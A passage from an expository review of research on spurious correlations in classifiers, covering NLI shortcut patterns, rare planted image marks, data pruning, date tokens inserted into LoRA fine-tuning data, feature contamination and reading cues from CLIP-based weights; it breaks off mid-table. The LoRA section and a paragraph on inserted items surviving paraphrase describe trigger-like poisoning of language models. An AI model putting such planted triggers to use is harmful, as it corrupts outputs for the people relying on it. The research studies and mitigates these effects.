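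They also checked whether high-scoring words affect trained models by giving a small language model trained on SNLI one word at a time. The model's average probability of contradiction was 12.5 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly associated with contradiction than for the 50 with the weakest association. The gaps were 14.7 points for entailment and 7.9 for neutral. So correlation predicts influence to some extent, at least on average. But Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a one-word input is very unlike a normal sentence pair. It is also impossible to tell from an average over 50 words which of them the model uses.

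Tests of single words also cannot find patterns like overlap, as Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*.

### Whether models ignore the premise

A network trained on data full of giveaways could learn to ignore the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more extensive pretraining. They selected SNLI examples likely to contain giveaways, then rewrote the premise to change the correct label and kept the hypothesis the same. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise set in a green field, and the new premise put the girl in the Sahara. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer for both premises.

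RoBERTa usually switched to the new label. It was right on about 73% of 300 edited SNLI examples and on 75% to 76% of 300 examples from a related task. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored 16% on the same SNLI examples. RoBERTa was clearly weaker when the label changed from neutral to entailment, where it was right in only 42% of cases, so something in hypotheses written to be neutral seems to make it keep the old label. Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that a high hypothesis-only score is a warning that a model might ignore the premise, but does not prove that it does.

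Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) used a different test in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, and their results were less reassuring. They replaced each premise with one from an unrelated example, which should turn an entailment or a contradiction into a neutral pair. Models trained on MultiNLI changed their answer in only 47% to 82% of cases. Models trained on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, did so in at least 97% of cases, even though part of the input also predicts the answers there. Strong correlations in the data therefore did not reliably predict what a model ignored.

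The two results are compatible. Srikanth and Rudinger's new premises were directly relevant to the hypothesis, while a random premise is usually unrelated to it. A network may use the premise when it is informative and otherwise rely on cues in the hypothesis. In *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025), a RoBERTa model given uninformative premises still showed a bias of 23 points towards hypotheses with such cues. But swapping premises at random cannot reveal every shortcut. As Elazar and colleagues note, a model that relied entirely on word overlap would pass their test, because unrelated sentences share few words.

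Reliance can also change while the model's weights stay the same. Elazar and colleagues gave GPT-3 solved MultiNLI examples in its prompt. It changed its answer for 93% of the random premises with no solved examples, but for only 62% with three for each label, even though it had become more accurate on ordinary test examples.

### From a correlation to an edit

These experiments measured reliance on the whole hypothesis or on a single suspected rule. Ravuru and Srivastava's method, UNMASK, tests many specific patterns separately. They took 5,000 MultiNLI training examples, with equal numbers of each label. GPT-4o, a large language model, read the examples in small batches without their labels and proposed surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. One pattern returns true when the two sentences share more than two words. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and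 172 remained after duplicates and faulty code were removed. Ten of those passed the statistical tests and ranked highest.

For each pattern and label, a two-by-two table counts the examples that have both, only the pattern, only the label, or neither. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of an association at least as strong as the observed one if pattern and label were unrelated, holding the row and column totals fixed. Ravuru and Srivastava corrected for the large number of tests and required an odds ratio of at least 1.5. The association also had to reappear in the 30% of examples they set aside. They ranked the remaining patterns by an equal mixture of odds ratio, precision and coverage. Precision is the share of examples with the pattern that have the label, and coverage is the share of examples with the label that contain the pattern.

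They then examined trained models, first screening them on counterexamples. A model that predicts a pattern's associated label unusually often on these examples may be using the pattern. All ten patterns passed this screen for both BERT and RoBERTa. Passing is not enough to show that a model uses a pattern, because examples that share a pattern often share other properties too.

The decisive test used edits. GPT-4o rewrote a sentence pair to remove the pattern but keep the relation between the sentences. Code checked that the pattern was gone, and a second language model labelled the new pair without knowing the original label. The effect of an edit is the model's probability for the associated label after the edit minus its probability before:

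$$\Delta p = p(\text{label} \mid \text{edited pair}) - p(\text{label} \mid \text{original pair})$$

If a model's probability of entailment falls from 90% to 75%, for example, $\Delta p$ is −15 percentage points. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a model as using a pattern if the average $\Delta p$ was below −3 points and statistically significant ($p < 0.01$ in a paired t-test). They repeated the test on three training runs of each model.

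Editing works as a test of reliance only if the correct label stays the same. A human reviewer checked 50 of the edited inference pairs and found that 45 kept their label under a strict reading. The failures were subtle, such as changing "never" to "rarely", but they could matter because even a perfect model should become less confident when an edit weakens a contradiction. If one edit in ten did so and lowered the probability by 50 points each time, the average would fall by 5 points even if the model used no shortcut.

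### Correlation and reliance compared

The table lists the ten patterns by odds ratio. The number of pairs is the number of distinct original examples in the editing test.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Coverage | Pairs | Change for BERT, in points | Counted as used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise; "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0% | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |
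| Opposite absolute words, such as "all" and "nothing", in the two sentences | Contradiction | 8.05 | 1.6% | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 6.4% | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise; "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 4.2% | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 88.5% | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
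| "And", "but" or "however" in premise; "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 2.0% | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 9.1% | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 38.7% | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 26.2% | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
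| Any of 21 negation words in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6% | 421 | −7.9 | Both |

A higher odds ratio did not mean a larger effect. The three overlap patterns have odds ratios close to 3, but removing them lowered BERT's probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points. The largest effect came from sharing more than two words, even though this is a particularly weak clue. Only 39% of the pairs with this pattern are entailments, compared with 33% of all pairs.

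The number of examples each pattern covers probably explains part of the difference. An odds ratio doesn't reflect how often a pattern occurs, and using a cue lowers a network's loss only on examples that contain it. The overlap patterns cover roughly 25% to 90% of the entailments, while the pattern with the highest odds ratio covers 1% of the contradictions. Overlap may also be easier to detect for a network that compares the words of both sentences directly.

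Coverage cannot explain why BERT used nine of the patterns and RoBERTa only six, since both models learned from the same data. The two have similar architectures, so RoBERTa's longer pretraining is a likely cause. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, BERT averaged about 10% accuracy and RoBERTa 81% on the HANS pairs where the general overlap rule gives the wrong answer. RoBERTa still counts as using overlap in the editing test, because overlap shifts its probabilities even when it doesn't determine the answer.

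Better pretraining does not reduce every kind of reliance on spurious correlations. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the procedure on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Six of the ten patterns they selected included terms for religious, racial or other identity groups. BERT and RoBERTa both used all ten, and removing them lowered the probability of "toxic" by 24 to 67 percentage points. With comments grouped by identity and label, worst-group accuracy was 56% for RoBERTa and 59% for BERT.

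### How good the evidence of non-use is

The most striking pattern, with an odds ratio of 10.01, rests on very few examples. The set-aside data contained about 1,500 pairs, roughly 500 of them contradictions. A coverage of 1% and a precision of 83% imply that the pattern occurred in about six of these pairs, five of which were contradictions. One more counterexample would have cut the odds ratio to about 5.

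The editing test for this pattern was also small, with only 27 pairs. BERT's average change was −7.4 points, larger than for two patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava count it as using, but the result was not statistically significant ($p = 0.113$ for BERT and 0.140 for RoBERTa). By their calculation, the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. They lean towards the view that the models don't use the pattern, but the results are too weak to settle the question.

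RoBERTa provides a firmer example. The pattern that combines "there", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis has an odds ratio of 5.39. In the test on 78 pairs, removing it had almost no effect on RoBERTa ($p = 0.911$), but the same edits lowered BERT's probability of contradiction by about 7 points. If BERT's drop had occurred only because the edits weakened the contradiction, RoBERTa's probability should have dropped too, so that explanation is less likely.

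Many of the patterns overlap. For example, any pair with "no" in the hypothesis also matches the general negation pattern. When several patterns occurred together, GPT-4o tried to remove all of them at once, and the edited pair counted towards the result for each pattern removed. One edit removed four patterns by changing the claim that "no one knows" a style of temple to say that the style is "unknown". The measured change is therefore an upper limit on any one pattern's effect, provided that all the patterns push the prediction the same way. A 10-point effect may come mostly from another pattern, while a result near zero after joint removal is evidence that none of the removed patterns has much effect.

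On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava also tried stricter edits that removed one pattern and left the others in place. Nine of the ten patterns still affected BERT, but the effect of interjections and exclamations was no longer significant ($p = 0.068$).

An edit may also remove a pattern as the code defines it but leave the underlying cue. In the temple example, the new hypothesis contains "cannot", which is not on the list of 21 negation words. A network that responds to negation in general would still respond to "cannot", so the test would underestimate how much the network relies on negation.

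### Disuse or redundancy in sentiment classification

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested a BERT model on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They used single sentences from SST-2 and full reviews from IMDB, and selected ten word patterns for each dataset, such as the presence of "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful". The average odds ratio was about 5 in both. Five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDB patterns occurred often enough to test. The model did not count as using any of them, and the average changes were only −0.26 points for SST-2 and −0.67 points for IMDB.

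They had expected this result because sentiment words express exactly what the label records, but that is a reason to expect a classifier to use such words. The likelier explanation is that each review contains plenty of other evidence. If an edit removes "superb" but keeps the review positive, other words must still convey approval. IMDB reviews average 231 words, so one word is rarely essential.

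Redundant evidence in a text can hide a classifier's reliance on a particular word. Suppose a classifier adds up the evidence in a review and converts the total score $s$ into a probability of "positive" with the formula $1/(1+e^{-s})$. If "superb" contributes 2 and the other words contribute 4, removing "superb" lowers the score from 6 to 4 and the probability from 99.8% to 98.2%. In a review with no other evidence, removing "superb" would lower the probability from 88% to 50%, even though the classifier relies on the word in the same way in both reviews.

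Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that a BERT model used the numerical ratings, such as "8/10", that appear in some IMDB reviews. Removing the rating changed the model's answer in 9% of 100 test reviews, while reversing it, for example by changing a 1 to a 9, changed the answer in 34%. Giving every positive review a 1 and every negative review a 10 changed 38% of the answers. A test that only removed the ratings would have missed most of their influence.

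Two other results suggest that BERT's sentiment predictions do depend on individual words. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, estimated how much each training example influenced a prediction. In a sentiment model, training examples tended to influence a prediction more if they contained the word most responsible for it. They did not find this link in an inference model. Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions that encode the eight IMDB patterns from BERT's internal representation, and accuracy fell from 92% to 72%. This suggests that the network stores these words together with information it needs for the task.

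The same doubt applies to RoBERTa's unused patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava edited examples from the models' own training data in which the pattern pointed to the right label. RoBERTa may have been nearly certain of the answer from the rest of the text, so that removing the pattern made little difference. A more sensitive test would add the pattern to pairs with a different label, or edit the counterexamples from the screening stage. The small changes show that RoBERTa does not need these patterns on ordinary examples, but it might still follow them when other evidence is weak or points to a different label.

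UNMASK is also limited to testing patterns that someone can write as a line of code. Length, word overlap and lists of words are easy to express this way, but topic and style are not. Román Jaimes observed that SNLI's neutral hypotheses often attribute an intention to someone in the photograph, as when a man doing tricks on a dirt bike is "practicing for BMX". A line of code can search for "practicing for", but it can't recognise invented intentions in general. Methods that start from a trained classifier's weights avoid this restriction because they look for what the classifier has learned without needing someone to write a rule first.

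## Cues learned from a few examples, or with no correlation at all

Natural language inference models did not use some strongly associated patterns. Networks can also learn cues that are barely detectable in the training data's statistics.

Researchers call such cues weak, but the word covers three different properties. A cue can be rare, such as a yellow square that appears in only five training images, all of aeroplanes. It can be loosely correlated, such as a blue tint that appears in half of all images and slightly more often with aeroplanes than with other objects. Or it can be faint, such as one altered pixel in every picture of an aeroplane. Rarity and loose correlation depend on how many images of each object contain the cue, while faintness makes the cue less available without changing those numbers.

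Suppose a dataset has 50,000 images, 5,000 from each of ten classes, and the tint is equally common in the nine classes other than aeroplanes.

| Cue | Images with the cue | Share of these that are aeroplanes | Odds ratio | Correlation with "aeroplane" | Best accuracy from this cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | 5 | 100% | Infinite | 0.03 | 10.01% |
| Blue tint | 25,000 | 12% | 1.6 | 0.07 | 11.1% |
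| Altered pixel | 5,000 | 100% | Infinite | 1 | 20% |

Guessing gets 10% of the images right, so using the square to classify the five images that have it adds a hundredth of a percentage point to accuracy. The odds ratio between the square and the class is infinite, but this is poor evidence with so few images. If the square were unrelated to the label, there would still be a 1 in 10,000 chance that all five images belonged to the same class. A search through 28,000 candidate cues that each occur five times would find about three such coincidences. If only one image has the square, counting is useless, because every cue that occurs once appears with only one class.

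A network that learns the square gains very little, but it also loses nothing, since the training data contain no counterexamples.

### One to three marked images among 50,000

In most early research on shortcuts, the spurious cue appeared in a large part of the data. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tested how few examples a network needs to learn such a cue. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), which have 60,000 training images each, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000. In each experiment they chose one class, such as the digit zero, and added a pattern to between 1 and 5,000 of its training images.

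The experiments used seven patterns. Three were small marks of increasing strength, and three were fixed grids of random noise that covered the whole image at different intensities. The seventh resembled the digit one, so it overlapped with the core cue of another class.

The researchers measured reliance with a "spurious score", the share of test images for which adding the pattern raised the network's probability for the chosen class by more than 10 percentage points. With the strongest noise pattern, three marked training images raised the score significantly on all three datasets, for both classes tested. In some cases, one marked image out of 60,000 was enough.

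Networks generally learned the noise patterns more easily than the small marks. Yang and colleagues suggest that a pattern spread over many pixels is easier to learn, but their noise patterns also changed the image more overall, so spread may not be the reason. The networks also learned the pattern that resembled a one. On CIFAR-10 they learned patterns even though random image shifts during training moved the patterns around.

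A 10-point rise doesn't necessarily change the network's answer. When Yang and colleagues added the pattern to test images from other classes, accuracy began to drop noticeably once around 10 to 100 training images contained it. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% across all their CIFAR-10 networks, so a standard test would not have revealed the cue.

They also tested natural cues, using NICO++, a collection of photographs labelled by object and setting, such as autumn or grass. They removed every training photograph with a particular setting, then put back a few that all showed the same object. In five of nine trials, ten such photographs were enough to make a pretrained ResNet-50 mistake other objects in that setting for that object significantly more often. In the other four trials, ten photographs had no significant effect. This result is weaker than the earlier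 one, which took only one to three images.

### Why a clear cue can afford to be rare

Yang and colleagues analysed a linear model that predicts labels of +1 and −1 by minimising squared error. If the pattern is rare and there is no penalty on large weights, adding the pattern to an input changes the prediction by approximately

$$u\,\frac{qR}{1+qR}$$

Here $q$ is the share of training examples that contain the pattern. $R$ is the pattern's signal-to-noise ratio, its squared size divided by the ordinary variance of the input where the pattern appears. The factor $u$ is the share of the label's variation that the core cue does not explain.

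With five marked images among 50,000, $q$ is 0.0001. A pattern with an $R$ of 100 has about 1% of its maximum effect, one with an $R$ of 10,000 has half, and one with an $R$ of a million has 99%. The corner of a handwritten digit image is almost always black, so the ordinary variance there is close to zero and $R$ is very large. A bright square there can have nearly its full effect even when it is extremely rare. Yang and colleagues describe this as a sharp transition between no marked examples and very few.

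The formula also suggests two remedies. Adding random noise to the inputs lowers $R$, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, makes the model less likely to use a feature that helps on only a few examples. Both reduced the spurious score of the neural networks with little loss of ordinary accuracy, but neither fully prevented them from learning the pattern. The researchers do not claim that the formula applies to neural networks.

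In *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, Bombari and Mondelli (2024) studied how two kinds of model, both simple enough to analyse exactly, memorise patterns that have nothing to do with the task. They split the memorisation of a pattern into two terms. The first is how much the model changes when one training example is added or removed, and the second is how similarly the model treats the pattern alone and the full example that contained it. They proved that this memorisation weakens as the model generalises better.

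### Why it matters which examples contain the cue

The factor $u$ implies that a rare cue gains influence only where the core cue is insufficient. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) found a similar dependence in neural networks at the level of individual examples.

They first trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 for ten passes through the data. They measured each training image's difficulty as the distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct answer. They then drew a line through the middle of 100 images from one class, which is 2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set. In one version these were the 100 easiest images of the class, and in the other the 100 hardest. After training a new network, they drew the same line on test images of a second class and counted how many the network assigned to the first.

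The network misclassified almost every image of the second class when the hard images had the line, but almost none when the easy images had it, even if the line was long. For groups of intermediate difficulty, the effect grew faster than the difficulty.

As in the parity example, the likely reason is that an example has less effect on the weights as the network assigns a higher probability to the right answer. If the network assigns it 99% from the object alone, the example's effect on the line's weights has a strength of 0.01. If it assigns only 20%, the strength is 0.8, which is 80 times as large. At the start of training, all images are equally hard for the network, and the networks with the line on easy images followed it in the first half of training. They stopped using it later, presumably because they had learned to recognise the objects without it.

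Mulchandani and Kim repeated the test with text. They removed every example with a negation word from MultiNLI, which left 191,504 training pairs, and added "never" to the end of 100 contradictions. They measured worst-group accuracy on neutral and entailment pairs ending in "never".

| Training data | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| No "never" | 67.4% |
| "Never" in the 100 easiest contradictions | 55.2% |
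| "Never" in the 100 hardest contradictions | 1.0% |

The last two training sets have the same counts of words and labels. "Never" occurs 100 times in each, always with a contradiction, so its odds ratio, predictivity and coverage are the same in both. No statistic relating the word to the label could show which model would almost always predict "contradiction" when the word appeared.

Mulchandani and Kim conclude that easy examples do not contribute to spurious correlations. That seems too strong for the text experiment, where the easy examples lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points. The hardest examples probably include some with wrong labels. In those, the core cue conflicts with the label, so the added word is one of the few things a network can use to fit the label.

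### Pruning the hardest examples

A developer who doesn't know the cue can't look for the hard examples that contain it. Methods that collect a network's early mistakes help only if the cue is strong. In the benchmarks for these methods, the cue usually appears in 95% to 97% of a class's examples.

Mulchandani and Kim created a harder case from the CelebA photographs. They trained a network to tell men from women, using a training set in which only men wore glasses. In one version, 10% of the men did. A few such photographs were enough to make the network considerably less accurate on women with glasses. But the photographs with glasses were no easier for the network than the others, so they could not be identified from its early mistakes. This remained true when half of the men wore glasses.

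Their remedy works without anyone identifying the cue. They train a network briefly, score the difficulty of every example, discard the same share of each class, hardest examples first, and train a new network on the rest. The cue is about as common among hard examples as among easy ones, so this also removes the hard examples that contain it. Pruning a small share of the data made the network substantially more accurate on women with glasses. It also helped on Hard ImageNet, a set of photographs with misleading backgrounds, where networks had mistaken dog sleds for skis.

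To check the explanation, the researchers removed only photographs of men with glasses. Removing the hardest 10% of these improved accuracy on women with glasses, but removing up to 97% of them, easiest first, did not.

The method backfires when the cue is strong, because examples with a strong cue are easy to learn and the hardest examples are mostly the counterexamples that the network needs. In that case, Mulchandani and Kim use group labels, which record whether each example contains the cue, and prune only the hard examples that do. Fazla and Hashemi (2026) point out in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* that these labels are typically unknown in practice.

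With group labels, pruning raised worst-group accuracy from 74.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds and from 65.9% to 75.9% on MultiNLI. The Waterbirds result was slightly better than those of the best competing methods tested, but on MultiNLI a method that gives extra weight to the worst-performing group did better, at 77.7%. Pruning also lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1% to 92.5%, although an announcement by NC State (2025), the researchers' university, said the technique had no significant adverse effects.

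### One added date in a film review

Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, tested a faint but common cue. They fine-tuned language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$, the adapted model uses $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices whose shared dimension is the rank. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 and a rank-64 adapter about 524,000.

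The researchers inserted a random date, such as "2014-09-25", into each training review of one class in the IMDB film reviews. They then added a date to all 25,000 test reviews, positive and negative. A model trained with dates in class 0 assigned 24,686 of the test reviews to class 0, and one trained with dates in class 1 assigned 24,488 to class 1. The comparison model without added dates split them 14,003 to 10,997.

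A single date is a tiny part of a typical review, but it appeared in every training review of one class and none of the other. Half the training set therefore contained it, and a rule based on the date alone would have classified every training review correctly. The experiment shows that a faint cue can dominate when its correlation with the label is perfect, but it doesn't show that a handful of marked reviews would be enough for a model to learn the cue.

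Mateos Salles and colleagues also trained models with dates inserted into only 25%, 50% or 75% of the reviews in one class. They measured each model's accuracy on a test set with dates in the same share of the same class, then subtracted its accuracy on the unmodified test set. They call the difference "degradation", although a positive number means that the model did better with the dates. The difference generally grew with the share of reviews that contained dates.

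The table gives this gap for IMDB models trained with dates in half the reviews of one class. Their training data had more date text in each marked review, equal to 10% of the review's original length.

| Model | Training steps | Gap at rank 1, in points | Gap at rank 64, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake, 22 million parameters | 500 | 20.1 | 7.0 |
| Snowflake, 22 million parameters | 5,000 | 7.0 | 4.3 |
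| Snowflake, 22 million parameters | 30,000 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Until convergence | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Higher rank, longer training and, in this comparison, a larger model all reduced the gap. Mateos Salles and colleagues interpret the effect of rank as greater robustness, but the maximum possible gap also depends on how good the model is at the task. Only a quarter of the test reviews contain dates, so the gap cannot exceed 25 points. If a model gets 96% of that class right without dates, the dates can add at most 1 point. A better model would therefore have a smaller gap even if a date still overrode everything else in the review. Adding dates to reviews of the other class, as in the first experiment, would be a better test.

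The worst cases were several small models that reached the highest possible gap, about 10 points, on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions with five answer options. These models must have almost never chosen the marked option unless a date was present.

With only one inserted item per review, rank had no consistent effect. In a 335-million-parameter Snowflake model, raising the rank from 1 to 64 increased the gap from 0.7 to 3.0 points for country names but reduced it from 4.2 to 3.6 for dates. LoRA is not the only cause of the gap, because training all the weights of a 3-billion-parameter model produced a gap of 14.8 points, larger than at any LoRA rank tested on that model with the heavier dose. A 24-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA still had a gap of 12.3 points.

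Paraphrasing the text with another language model reduced the success rate of manipulation from 50% to 19%. The paraphrases dropped stray markup and punctuation but often kept names and numbers, which can look like part of the text. For inserted items that usually survived paraphrasing, manipulation still succeeded in 62% to 85% of cases.

### Features that do not predict the label

The square, the word "never" and the date each appeared with only one label. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Contamination* that a network can also learn features that are statistically independent of the label.

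In their model, the label $y$ is +1 or −1, and each input is a sum of core and background features:

$$x = \sum_{j \in \text{core}} y z_j m_j + \sum_{j \in \text{background}} z_j m_j$$

The $m_j$ are mutually perpendicular directions, and the $z_j$ are random strengths between 0 and 1. A core feature changes sign with the label. A background feature is always positive and equally strong in both classes, so it gives no information about the label.

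The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. A unit with weights $w$ is active for an example $x$ if $w \cdot x$ is positive. Otherwise it outputs zero and learns nothing from the example.

When an example $x$ activates a unit whose output counts towards +1, training adds a small multiple of $x$ to the unit's weights if the example is in class +1, and subtracts a small multiple of $x$ if it is in class −1. Because the weights start at random values, some of these units initially respond slightly more to class +1. Training strengthens their weights on the core features, which are positive for class +1 and negative for class −1, until these units respond to nearly all examples of class +1 and almost none of class −1.

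Each example of class +1 also adds its background features to the weights. Examples of class −1 contain the same background features and would cancel this by subtracting them, but the unit is now inactive for those examples, so the background weights keep growing.

Suppose that such a unit is active for 95% of class +1 and 5% of class −1, and that every feature has an average strength of 0.5. While all the examples still contribute to learning, the average push on a background weight is proportional to

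$$0.5 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.95 - \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.05\right) = 0.225$$

For a core weight, the two classes push in the same direction, so their contributions add up to 0.25. The background weight therefore grows 90% as fast as the core weight, although the background does not predict the class. In a linear network, every unit is active for every example, so the two classes' pushes on the background weight cancel. Zhang and colleagues call the effect in ReLU networks feature contamination, and proved that linear networks avoid it for this reason.

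Contamination does little harm as long as the background stays the same. Suppose that for a typical example of class +1, the core features contribute 3 to a unit's input and the background contributes 2, for a total of 5. If the background changes in the test images and contributes −2 instead, the total falls to 1. For an example where the core features contribute only 1.5, the total falls to −0.5 and the unit switches off, even though the core features still indicate the right class.

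Zhang and colleagues proved that the network's loss approaches zero on data like the training set but stays substantial after such a shift. Their loss function also penalises correct answers whose margin is too small, so the theorem does not give an error rate.

The network relies on the background in the sense that changing it changes the output, but the background is a contaminating feature, not a spurious cue. It strengthens or weakens the units for both classes, whereas a spurious cue pushes the answer towards the label it went with in training. Each background is already equally common in both classes (an odds ratio of 1), so balancing the dataset would not help, and a search for correlations with the label would not detect the problem.

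The evidence from realistic networks is less direct. Zhang and colleagues added the same red border to CIFAR-10 images of every class, and a ResNet-32 trained on them learned visibly redder features. This suggests that the network learned the colour, but it doesn't show that accuracy suffered.

Zhang and colleagues also trained new networks to copy the internal representations of CLIP, a model pretrained on a very large collection of images and captions, using only ImageNet pictures. With a linear classifier on top, one copy reached 69.9% accuracy on ImageNet, close to the original's 70.4%. On five related test sets with different styles and settings, the copy averaged 31.6% and the original 39.4%. They argue that spurious correlations in CLIP's representations should harm both networks about equally, so something else must explain the gap. But the copy could have learned its own shortcuts.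 If a particular background in ImageNet usually accompanies one of CLIP's internal features, the copy can use that background to predict the feature, which would fail on new images where the two don't occur together.

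## ImageNet and CelebA: reading learned cues from a classifier's weights

Every training example can affect a classifier's weights, so researchers can search the weights for learned cues without writing a rule for each one. Păduraru and colleagues do this with a method called BEE (Bridging Explainability and Embeddings). It compares the weights with a long list of words and phrases and picks out those that each class's weights have come to resemble. Earlier versions were called ConceptDrift and WASP (*WASP*, 2024).

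Păduraru and colleagues argue that a correlation in the training data may have no effect on a model if it is harder to learn than the class itself, so searching the data can raise false alarms. This is one reason to examine the model's weights.

### A space shared by images and words

BEE relies on models such as CLIP, which has one network for images and another for text. Each network turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that defines a direction. CLIP's training moved each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. A photograph of a fire truck therefore lies closer to "fire truck" than to "peafowl". The dot product measures this closeness, and it ranges from −1 to 1 because all the embeddings have length 1.

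This already gives a classifier that needs no labelled images. It embeds the name of each class and chooses the one closest to the image. BEE starts from this classifier, so the initial weights of class $k$ are

$$w_k^0 = M(\text{name of class } k)$$

where $M$ is the embedding model. BEE then trains the weights on labelled images with cross-entropy loss and leaves CLIP itself unchanged. The result is a linear probe whose weights lie in the same space as words.

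During training, a photograph with label $k$ and embedding $z$ adds a small multiple of $(1-p_k)z$ to the weights of class $k$, where $p_k$ is the probability the classifier gave to that class. It also subtracts a small multiple of $p_j z$ from the weights of every other class $j$. If many photographs of fire trucks also show firefighters, their embeddings reflect both, and the weights for "fire truck" move towards both. Photographs labelled "ambulance" that show firefighters would move these weights away from firefighters. If the dataset has no such photographs, little counteracts the movement towards firefighters.

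### From weights to a list of phrases

BEE finds candidate phrases by using one model to caption the training images and another program to extract keywords from the captions. It then uses a language model and WordNet, a database of word meanings, to remove words that name the class. For a dataset of birds, "bird in a bamboo forest" becomes "bamboo forest", and "pelican" is removed because a pelican is a kind of bird. This left 294 candidates for Waterbirds and 280 for CelebA. For ImageNet, Păduraru and colleagues filtered with WordNet alone and kept 368,170.

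The score of phrase $c_i$ for class $k$ is its similarity to that class's trained weights minus its lowest similarity to any class:

$$s_{k,i} = w_k^\top M(c_i) - \min_{k'} w_{k'}^\top M(c_i)$$

An invented example with three classes shows the effect of the subtraction.

| Phrase | Similarity to "fire truck" | Similarity to "ambulance" | Similarity to "peafowl" | Score for "fire truck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
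| Firefighter | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Street | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Photograph | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

"Photograph" is fairly similar to "fire truck", but it is just as similar to the other classes, so it cannot help separate them. One phrase can count as a cue for several classes, because the formula subtracts the similarity to the least similar class and not to the most similar other class. "Firefighter", for example, also scores 0.19 for "ambulance".

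BEE then sorts the scores for each class from highest to lowest and smooths the curve. It draws a straight line from the highest score to the lowest and cuts the list where the curve falls furthest below the line. This usually keeps the phrases ranked before the scores level off.

The score depends on the final weights, not on how much they changed during training. "Firefighter" was probably close to "fire truck" before BEE's training, because captions often mention the two together. A high score may therefore reflect both CLIP's pretraining and the new dataset.

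Some high scores seem to reflect resemblance rather than a spurious correlation. The top phrases for "bald eagle" are "osprey flying" and "osprey", followed by "row of american flags". Those for "coffeemaker" describe kettles and a thermos, and those for "ballpoint pen" include "markers" and "sharpie". The WordNet filter keeps "osprey" because an osprey is not a kind of bald eagle. The flags do look like a spurious cue, but someone has to read the list to tell them apart from the osprey, and then test whether a classifier responds to them.

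### Firefighters beside a peafowl

For "fire truck", the four highest-scoring phrases are all about firefighters, a class ImageNet doesn't have. ImageNet's validation images did not include the combinations of animals and cues that Păduraru and colleagues wanted to test, so they generated images with FLUX.1-dev. For each of three animals, they made 1,000 pictures of the animal by itself and 1,000 of the same kind of animal with a suspected cue for another class. The classifier was a CLIP model trained on ImageNet, with 82.4% accuracy on the validation images.

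| Animal | Added cue | Class linked to the cue | Animal recognised without the cue | Animal recognised with the cue | Given the linked class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | Fire truck | 100% | 5.3% | 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | Crossword | 47.5% | 0.9% | 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | American lobster | 99.8% | 10.6% | 37.2% |

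The firemen are the clearest case, because nearly all the misclassified pictures were assigned to the class that BEE had predicted. With the newspaper and the shrimp, the classifier gave more than half of the pictures a label that was neither the animal's nor the linked class's. Something else in those scenes must also have misled it, such as the other food on the plate or the smaller size of the dog. Testing pictures with an added object that BEE had scored low would have shown how many of the errors come from adding any object at all.

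It is also unclear how many of BEE's phrases would pass such a test. The researchers had to check by hand that the generated images showed the right things, so they measured only a few cues at scale.

They then gave the same pictures to dozens of other ImageNet classifiers. All of them recognised at least 99.8% of the peafowl without firemen, but with firemen the share recognised ranged from 4.6% for AlexNet, a network from the early 2010s, to 99.7% for a large vision transformer. For several architectures they tested two sets of weights, the second from a newer training recipe.

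| Network | Peafowl recognised beside firemen, older weights | Peafowl recognised beside firemen, newer weights |
|---|---|---|
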